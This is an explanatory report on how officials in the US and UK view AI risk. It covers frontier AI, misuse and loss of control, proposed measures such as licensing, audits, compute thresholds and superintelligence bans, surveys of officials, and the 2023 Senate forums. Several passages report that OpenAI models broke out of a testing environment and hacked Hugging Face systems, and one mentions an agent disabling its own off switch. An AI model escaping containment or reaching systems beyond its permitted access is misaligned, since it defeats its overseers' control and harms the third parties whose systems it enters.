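# Government officials' views on AI risk and why they have not agreed on what to do

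## Frontier AI, the risks officials name and the measures they choose among

On 13 September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked everyone at a closed meeting of senators and technology executives whether government had a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, but no plan followed. Time reported that people in Washington found it much easier to agree on high-level talk of "existential risks" than on any specific constraint.

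### Frontier AI

Most of the argument since then has concerned frontier AI models and the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard met this definition in 2023, but models of that strength would fall well short of it now. The definition excludes narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

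Developers make such a model in two phases. During pre-training, the model predicts each next word in millions or billions of documents. Its predictions are random at first and improve as the training procedure corrects its errors. Most of its core abilities come from this phase. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, selected set of data to steer its behaviour. The developer can then turn the model into an AI agent by adding tools, such as a web browser, and a program that has the model write a plan and execute it step by step.

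The UK paper also warns that users and researchers frequently find abilities in a released model that pre-release tests missed, and that nobody can reliably predict which specific abilities a model will gain from more computing power. This matters for nearly every policy officials have proposed since, because both regulators and the companies that build the models start with incomplete evidence of what a model can do.

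### The risks

Officials name four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, harm to jobs and rights, and the loss of national advantage.

Misuse means using a model to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House since July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if the user could not have found it in public sources such as textbooks.

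Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them, but not all legislators define it that way. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control to include a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", even if the operator can switch it off at once. Read literally, this covers both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and an agent that disables its own off switch. Officials who use the term can therefore mean very different events.

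Since July 2026 officials have had a real case to cite. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Some legislators group misuse and loss of control together. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, puts catastrophic risk first and includes in it both cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend.

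Harm to jobs and rights is less dramatic, and some of it is already happening. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told a later Senate forum that AI presents "a very real and pressing risk to the workforce", and at another forum he named the damage that biased systems can do to marginalized communities. Researchers and journalists have documented arrests of people whom facial recognition software had misidentified.

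The risk of losing national advantage is a reason not to slow AI development. When Schumer opened the September 2023 meeting, he said that China was investing huge resources and that "We could fall behind, to the detriment of our national security." A rule that slows American developers may make misuse or loss of control less likely, but it may also let China take the lead if Chinese developers don't slow down too.

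Specialists disagree about which of these dangers is the most serious. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) compare AI with climate science, where most experts agree on the main danger and argue about the remedy. They saw no such agreement about AI and warned UK policymakers that the confusion could stall useful measures and let the loudest voices, often from industry, set the agenda. Their warning, made in August 2023, was a forecast and wasn't based on a count of stalled measures.

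### Four questions

Officials face four questions about AI: whether the risk is real, whether action is urgent, what the action should achieve, and which body should adopt which measure. An official who calls AI dangerous has answered only the first. A good deal of the disagreement starts with the later questions, but some starts earlier. In 2023 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote that Congress understood so little about AI that it would do more harm than good, and proposed to "pause before we regulate".

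Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, both cited AI systems that had escaped OpenAI's restrictions in July 2026 when they pressed for legislation, which Houchin did within the week. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin said that "America must lead the world in artificial intelligence" and backed public reporting and audits for the largest developers. Sanders wanted to stop companies from building systems that people cannot fully control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls for an immediate pause and a permanent ban. The two proposals conflict because a pause could end the American lead Houchin wants to keep,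 while audits would let the work Sanders fears continue.

Officials also consider whether a measure can pass Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the same bill as Houchin, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He said the bill was imperfect but supported it because he thought it could "actually pass this Congress".

Officials who agree on what a rule should say can still disagree about who should make it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel at which a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all accepted that AI needs more oversight but split over whether a federal law should override existing state requirements.

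### The measures

The table lists nine measures that officials have proposed or used. Many of the penalties come from US bills that had not become law by early December 2026, so they show what legislators proposed rather than what any company has paid. The terms for the pause and the ban come from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat sponsoring it in the House.

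| Measure | What it requires | Who applies it | What a breach costs | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | A company publicly promises tests, safeguards or disclosure | The company itself | Nothing in law; bad publicity | Companies keep costly promises even when rivals don't |
| Transparency rules and incident reporting | Developers publish safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | A regulator, with attorneys general | Up to $1M per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan | Developers notice their own incidents, and officials can act on the reports |
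| Independent audits | Outside auditors check a developer's safety plans and practice | Private auditors under government licence | Up to $1M per violation per day in the same bill | Enough skilled auditors who don't depend on the industry |
| Government testing before release | Developers open their models to official testers | The Energy Department in the U.S. Senate bill | At least $1M a day | Tests that reveal dangerous abilities; secure laboratories and staff |
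| Licensing | Developers obtain permission before they build or release a model | A regulator; Scripps News describes a new federal department | Loss of the licence and surrender of the technology | A regulator able to judge safety |
| Liability | Developers compensate the people their models harm | Courts | Damages | Victims can prove the cause, and the company can pay |
| Export controls on chips | Sellers obtain a licence before they ship advanced chips to certain countries | The exporting country's government | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches | Few countries make such chips, and smugglers can't fill the gap |
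| Development pause | Developers stop work on more capable models until a stated condition holds | The national government | Up to 20 years in prison in the plan of Sanders and Casar | Officials can detect large training runs, and rivals abroad stop too or stay behind |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody develops or deploys it | A new cabinet-level agency in the same plan | Up to 20 years in prison; for a company, dissolution | A definition that catches the future system and spares today's |

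Voluntary commitments are the easiest to adopt. Speaking outside the 2023 meeting, Schumer gave the usual objection that "rogue companies" would refuse to go along and would drag the others down to their level (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The approach still has supporters. In September 2026, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill for federal guidelines on AI agents. Common Dreams pointed out that companies would be free to ignore the guidelines.

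A June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Government testing is different from licensing. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer may release a model only if it takes part in the testing programme and hands over what the Energy Department requests, which can include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The bill does not let the department block a release because of a bad result. The department reports its findings and, within 360 days of enactment, sends Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, which must cover licensing requirements among other things. A licensing authority must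 approve or reject each applicant, so it needs a standard for what is safe enough and people who can apply it. Representative Pramila Jayapal would give legislators part of that decision. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) outlines her plan, under which AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress.

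The FRONTIER Act would leave the same judgment to private auditors, who would decide whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That comparison is hard to make because the benefits are commercial and scientific, while the risk is a small chance of mass death. The sponsors seem to have doubted the auditors' independence from the industry, since the bill orders the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report on it every year. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend that one model, at first for up to 45 days, which is a much narrower measure than a general pause.

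Part of liability's appeal is that it doesn't require an expert regulator. In a 2023 blueprint, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making AI companies legally liable when their systems "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". But courts usually act after the harm, and no company can pay out more than it is worth, so liability is better suited to a harm like a wrongful arrest than to one like an epidemic.

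A ban's effect depends on how it defines the systems it covers. Sanders and Casar would apply theirs to any system that either can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which calls only for the study of superintelligence, sets three conditions that must all be met: the system works autonomously for long stretches, it matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks, and it could plausibly modify itself in ways that escape human control.

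*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the ban describes. The objection has some force, because the sponsors' summary doesn't explain how to test for "a broad range". Casar had told reporters in September that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a court might not read the definition as he intends.

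### Compute thresholds

Several of these rules cover only certain models, which legislators have mostly defined by the amount of computation used in training. A developer comes under such a rule if training its model took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the California statute that Counsel Stack reproduces, and a bill text from the New York State Senate. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a threshold of 10^25 for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

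The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the lower one, 10^25. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training with 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips about 96 days, while 10^25 would take 3,000 chips the same time. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would have to stop work under the lower threshold but would have no obligations under the higher one.

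California counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards the computing total, along with the original training run. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on improvements therefore reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. California requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

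Computation is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The UK government paper cites research that better algorithms roughly halved the computation needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, if a model takes just over 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 5 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the threshold. Better tools can also make an existing model more capable with little extra computation. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by rule, which would keep smaller developers exempt as training runs grow, but the office's summary mentions no power to lower it. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but only Congress could bring it into force.

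### Moratorium and pause

The word "moratorium" causes some confusion in this debate because people use it for opposite policies. A state-law moratorium forbids US states to make or enforce AI laws for a set time, while companies can keep developing AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year version from a budget bill. A development pause would stop companies from developing AI but still let states legislate. Sanders has proposed another kind of moratorium in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* explains that the bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes AI legislation. Developers could still train new models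 in existing centers.

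## What officials know and think: surveys, interviews and briefings

Surveys and private interviews are better evidence of what officials believe than speeches and press releases, which are written for an audience, because respondents rarely have to put their names to an answer. But researchers have surveyed officials about AI much less often than they have surveyed voters, and many of the officials they reached hold local or state office and have no vote on national AI laws. Most of the questions are about whether AI is risky and whether governments should act, and few make respondents choose between measures.

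### Support for regulation in general

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls such officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 524 officials answered. A different sample of 504 answered the same questions in May and June 2023. Across the two surveys, 57% of respondents were Republicans.

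The officials rated their agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" on a five-point scale. The share who agreed rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. The surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, from the effects of the many other developments in AI that year.

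Each official also rated whether five policies, drawn at random from a list of fifteen, would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Across both years, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". Only 52% favoured auditing hiring software for bias, and 58% opposed a universal basic income.

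Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2023 in support for any of the fifteen policies. But a change in support for a single policy was much harder to detect than a change on the general question about regulation, because everyone answered the general question and only about a third of the sample saw any one policy. For the rule on safe, robust and fair systems, the confidence interval for the change runs from a slight fall to a rise of 0.37 points on the five-point scale, and its upper end equals the rise on the general question. The evidence therefore isn't strong enough to conclude that officials became more supportive of regulation in general but not of any specific policy.

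Agreement with the general statement is weak evidence of support for a particular measure. A measure has a stated duty, a body that applies it and a consequence for breach, and the statement includes none of these. A mayor who dislikes facial recognition and a county commissioner who worries about factory jobs can both agree with it, as can officials who want one federal law to override the states and officials who want the opposite. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing, while a legislator who votes for compulsory audits has to confront the companies that would pay for them and use time that could have gone to another bill.

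Democratic and Republican officials differed much more on the policies they wanted than on the effects they expected from AI. Large majorities of officials thought AI would increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), and 53% thought it would weaken American democracy. The parties differed significantly on only two of 17 questions about AI's effects, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic on both. They differed significantly on 13 of the 15 policies, with Democrats more in favour each time. They did not differ significantly on data privacy or a ban on facial recognition by the police.

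The parties have long disagreed over several of those thirteen policies, such as higher corporate taxes and a stronger safety net, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The widest gap, about 1.7 points on the five-point scale, was over a universal basic income. But the parties also differed over rules written for AI, with a gap of about 0.6 points on the rule for safe, robust and fair systems. An official's forecast of what AI will do is therefore a poor guide to which rules the official will accept. The reason isn't clear from the survey, though differing trust in government is a likely one.

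Officials' worry about AI probably rose between the two years, along with their support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues report that expectations of AI's effects held steady, but that result depends on counting "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they instead estimated the missing opinions statistically, officials were significantly more pessimistic in 2023 than in the earlier survey about quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. On a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, the share expecting harm rose from 35% to 55%.

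### How a shared concern becomes a party issue

State legislators also agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combine a survey with four case studies of state AI laws. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of just under 2%. Asked whether it was better to start regulating AI now or to wait, 65% chose to start now. Offered a choice between two views, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said that its benefits were tremendous and its risks would be fairly easy to handle. Support for the "careful management" of AI, a phrase that is hard to oppose, was 96%.

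Although 65% wanted to start regulating at once, fewer supported specific laws. Privacy legislation was the most popular, at 64%, followed by a requirement that companies assess the risks of certain AI products, at 45%. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want formal government regulation (67% compared with 38%). Another 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

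Jacobson and colleagues report no significant difference between the parties on urgency, but only about 43 of their respondents were Democrats. A sample that small could easily miss a gap of 15 points. The large differences, such as the one over formal regulation, are therefore more believable than the apparent agreements.

The case studies suggest how the parties come to divide over a new issue. When AI first reached state legislatures, neither party had a settled position on it. A party's position could come from how legislators defined the problem, which policy tool they proposed, who testified, and which existing policy area the issue became attached to.

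In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Some opponents denied that the bias existed, and others said the existing bail system was the greater injustice. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement and argued for transparency, so the public could inspect how the software worked. The revised bill passed unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft it.

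A 2019 Illinois law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify job candidates and obtain their consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. An amendment two years later used a different policy tool, requiring some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it carried no penalty.

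In 2021 Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing without any Republican votes. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academic testified. In 2022 the state passed a law limiting facial recognition by police and schools, with the support of six academics and some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind the 2022 law "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's backers attach a new issue to whichever area of policy is least divided. The backers combined policing, where the parties were far apart, with education.

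The Colorado comparison can't show which of the four factors mattered, because the witnesses, the industry and the subject all changed at once. The researchers also chose only bills that became law, so they couldn't observe any that party conflict had blocked. Their most useful idea is "pseudo-consensus". A Republican may vote for a notification rule because it demands little and makes the use of AI respectable, while a Democrat may vote for it as a first step towards a stricter rule. They appear to agree until somebody proposes the stricter rule. If this is right, a bipartisan vote for a disclosure law is poor evidence of how the same legislators would vote on licensing.

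By 2026, views on AI in the US Congress were split largely along party lines. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, collected members' public statements on AI and the bills they had sponsored, and classified members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. Among them, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party held the other party's majority view.

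Several Republicans told her they wanted fewer rules, and some gave competition with China as a reason, but none said there should be no regulation. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, recalled that the parties once worked together on AI. "A lot of that bipartisanship ground to a halt," he said.

Mathur describes her method as subjective, and she emailed every member to ask whether the label was fair. Forty-eight gave interviews or sent statements, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after their offices objected. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects could leave the country with "a revolution on our hands". In his statement to her, he also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". The database therefore records the position members want to be known for, which may differ from what they think.

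It also measures attitudes to AI as a whole. A member who wanted to protect state AI laws would probably count as critical, and one who wanted faster permits for data centers as positive. The second member could still be more afraid than the first of losing control of an AI system.

A poll of the Ohio General Assembly on 2 March 2026 asked which level of government should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports that 40 members responded. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% wanted federal regulation, 40% wanted state regulation, 8% wanted none and 24% were undecided.

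These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans exactly. If so, 18 of the 40 wanted federal rules, 11 wanted state rules, 9 hadn't decided and only 2 opposed regulation. No answer had a majority. With so few respondents, a few different answers would have changed the percentages considerably. Members interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply.

The other poll, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, covered congressional staff. HillFaith (2026), a Christian ministry to congressional aides, announced that 57% of House and Senate aides in the survey favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. Its press release doesn't give the sample size, dates or full question. The word "reasonable" also makes agreement easy, because respondents can imagine whichever combination they think is sensible. The release also describes the Senate's 2023 AI forums as ongoing. The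 figure suggests that many aides don't want Congress to exclude the states from regulating AI, but it doesn't support much more than that.

### How much officials know

Many officials doubt they know enough to make decisions about AI. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials said they wouldn't feel adequately informed if they had to make such decisions in their position, and 30% said they would. (The paper's detailed results give the first figure as 54%.) Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

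Members of the UK Parliament, who do make national law, were no more confident. YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023, in a sample meant to match the make-up of the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. Given the sample size, the second figure could be off by about seven points in either direction, but it would still be a minority.

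These are self-ratings, so a low score doesn't prove ignorance. An MP who has read widely about AI may feel less sure of its implications than one who has read a single newspaper article. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a more direct account. In it, García Martínez describes meetings she held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, an advocacy group. Just over a third of the lawmakers she briefed were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She also held eight meetings with staff alone.

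She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, though this is her impression and she mentions no questionnaire. Most had occasionally used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that it was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assured her that if a company built something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. She works for a group that has a stronger case for briefings if lawmakers know little. But her estimate agrees with the YouGov figures from two years earlier, and the remarks she reports are specific enough to be useful.

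Part of the trouble is that legislators have few staff. An MP typically has three to five employees, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. García Martínez found that hardly anyone in these offices could set aside serious time for AI. Several MPs and their staff told her that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, but that they rarely heard from anyone about its risks.

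American legislators have more aides, but many are young. According to HillFaith, there are 12,000 congressional aides, their average age is 27, and more than half use AI at work regularly or sometimes. Senators themselves may use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). This limited experience probably matters more now than in 2023, because someone who has only seen a chatbot draft a letter has little reason to expect an agent to break out of a testing environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

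In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan body whose specialists studied new technical questions for Congress, from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Congress set up the office in 1974, and House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Moran, who writes for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, says that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or roughly 350 people.

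Moran is persuasive about where legislators get their information. Those without analysts of their own will rely on whoever is available, and the companies have the money to make themselves available. His argument is weaker if he means that the closure explains why Congress has done so little about AI. Such an office could have told members what a model can do and how far to trust a company's tests. But the Ohio legislators disagreed about whether Washington or the states should regulate, which the office could not have settled, so better-informed officials might still not agree on a measure.

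### How a warning sounds to a busy official

Nathan and Hyams, two researchers at the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people about how governments handle catastrophic risks for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Some interviewees were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All of them dealt with AI or biotechnology. The researchers started with trusted contacts and asked them for further names, so the sample isn't representative, and it probably includes a higher proportion of people interested in catastrophic risk than most government offices do.

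The interviewees were deeply sceptical, mainly about whether governments were ready. One who had written AI policy wasn't sure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, just as the United States had taken terrorism seriously only after September 2001.

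Interviewees gave several reasons for inaction. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to win steady funding because governments treat each emergency as a freak event. An international civil servant said that bodies like the World Bank respond to the news cycle and to competition with other agencies for funding. Another interviewee thought that a shortage of attention might matter as much as bad incentives, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. More staff would help officials who have no time to think about a risk, but would do little if they have thought about it and see no advantage in acting.

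Vocabulary was a further obstacle. One interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders and sounded "too far out", and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within three to five years people could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". A leading AI policymaker found it hard to make general conversations about such dangers meaningful. But an interviewee who tries to influence legislators described persuading a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which moved a significant sum into research on the ethics of one such risk. This person said the member of Congress neither understood the subject nor cared about it.

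Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the same difficulty from the side of those giving the warnings. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) calls much AI policy work "eschatological", meaning that the people who do it literally believe AI could end the world. He argues that they often don't notice how crazy this sounds or consider what else an official is thinking about.

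He imagines a senior policymaker's morning. Over breakfast, the official thinks about a land war in Europe and the risk of inflation. On the way to work, the official worries that the United States and China are heading for conflict. At the office, a classified briefing describes seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the official makes it the priority now.

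The second half of the argument, which is perhaps more important, concerns an official who believes the warning and acts on it. If the policy works, it prevents a disaster that most people had never heard of and few of the others expected. The official can't prove that the disaster would have happened, so he or she gets little credit. When the official asks the expert for reassurance, the expert replies that these were the minimum steps and that the danger has grown in the meantime. An official who acts on AI therefore uses up political capital without ever learning whether the decision was right.

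Clark offers a thought experiment, and he works for a company with a large stake in AI policy. But the Nathan and Hyams interviews support his points about vocabulary and about how rarely officials act before a disaster.

ControlAI's experience is evidence against the first half of the argument. García Martínez asked the lawmakers she briefed to support the group's campaign in public, and one in three did. These lawmakers acknowledged a concern that AI poses a risk of human extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never support wording that strong. Who appeared to be giving the warning seems to have mattered a lot. García Martínez showed lawmakers a 2023 statement on extinction risk and the names of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had signed it.

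The one-in-three figure needs considerable caution. In one way it is better than a survey answer, because the lawmakers took a public position that a journalist or an opponent could quote back at them. But it covers only people who agreed to a meeting. García Martínez followed up persistently with those who didn't reply and doesn't report how many she approached in total, so the supporters may be a third of a group that was already curious. The lawmakers heard one side of the argument, from an advocate, on a subject most of them hardly knew. Her account also doesn't show whether they held the same view six months later.

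They also had to do little to support the campaign. A call for "targeted regulation" doesn't specify a regulator or a penalty, so two supporters could vote on opposite sides of an actual bill. Her results therefore aren't evidence for or against the second half of Clark's argument. A peer can sign a statement and go back to other work, but Clark's senior official has to find the money, draft the rule and defend it against the companies.

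Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on timing. He says that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything but laissez-faire made sense. He has a stake in the matter, since he runs one of the companies that would have to obey the rules. But he also concedes that nobody knew what form AI's effects would take, so good policy would have been difficult to design even if officials had wanted it.

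### The evidence on frontier risk

Most of these researchers asked about AI in general rather than frontier AI specifically. The table shows how closely each one's questions addressed frontier AI.

| Source | Who took part | When | Nearest it came to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan and Hyams | 16 people in or around government | Late 2019 to 2020 | The dangers of new technology over 50–100 years |
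| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 US state legislators' offices | December 2021 to early 2022 | "Social and ethical risks"; autonomous weapons |
| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 local US officials | 2022 and 2023 | The chance of a great-power war; "safe, robust, and fair" systems |
| Appraise | 108 UK MPs | May 2023 | The speed of AI's development |
| García Martínez | Over 70 UK parliamentarians | Late 2024 to May 2025 | Extinction risk, in a campaign they could support |
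| HillFaith | US congressional aides, number not given | Published February 2026 | "Black-box" algorithms |
| Axios | 40 Ohio legislators | March 2026 | Nothing in the published results |
| NOTUS | 256 members of the US Congress | 2026 | General attitude to AI |

The two sources that dealt most directly with catastrophe are among the least representative. One is a set of 16 interviews from before ChatGPT, and the other is an advocacy group's account of its own meetings. The larger surveys have better samples, but their questions don't separate frontier risk from other concerns about AI. An official who favours regulation for "safe, robust, and fair" systems may be thinking of a biased hiring tool or of an AI that helps to build a weapon. Among local US officials, 56% expected AI to make a great-power war more likely. Such a war would be catastrophic, but armies could make one more likely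 by using narrow systems, without any frontier model.

None of these sources can therefore show what share of national legislators think a loss of control is likely, or what share would vote for licensing or a development pause. They do suggest that, on AI in general, many officials don't feel well informed, large majorities of local and state officials accepted the case for regulation, and the parties differed more on remedies than on dangers.

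The same party split may not apply to frontier risk. The widest gaps in the surveys were over taxes, welfare, policing and the size of government, on which the parties had fixed positions long before AI. Neither party has a long-held position on an AI system that escapes its operators. By Jacobson and colleagues' reasoning, a new technical problem like this should divide legislators less, at least until somebody proposes a strong remedy. The early bills fit this, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act both have sponsors from each party. But a bill needs only a few sponsors, and they may not be typical of their parties.

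All five opinion surveys in the table also predate July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Until then, officials who worried about loss of control had to rely on forecasts and laboratory tests as evidence. The surveys can't show how many officials have changed their minds since.

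## The US Senate's AI Insight Forums, 2023–2024

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings at which US senators heard from more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. Schumer convened them to prepare for legislation. They led to a policy roadmap that recommended substantial research funding and left nearly every decision about regulating AI to the Senate's committees.

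### Altman's case for licensing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested one of the strictest measures available four months before the first forum. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might consider "licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of the most capable models, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He wanted the requirements to apply above a capability threshold, but his opening statement didn't explain how to measure capabilities. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that he also proposed a new agency, either American or global.

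Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead asked Congress at the same hearing to regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself, with the strongest rules for the riskiest uses. Under that approach, a hiring tool could face strict tests for bias while a company could train a new frontier model without needing permission.

Altman's idea of a federal AI agency had support in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who backed it at the hearing. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had the same choice with AI. But Durbin pointed out that the Senate exists to slow things down. In Fox News' *Congress is 'clearly behind on AI,' needs bipartisan effort to pass regulations*, J.D.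 Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, said that month that Congress was "clearly behind on AI" and that his party's answers would differ a lot from the Democrats'.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. He told senators that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Senators who favoured licensing could no longer cite him as a company head who supported it.

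### Schumer's framework

Schumer set out his own plan on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called it the SAFE Innovation Framework, after security, accountability, the foundations of democracy, and explainability, meaning that users can find out why a system gave a particular answer. He put innovation ahead of all of these as the "north star".

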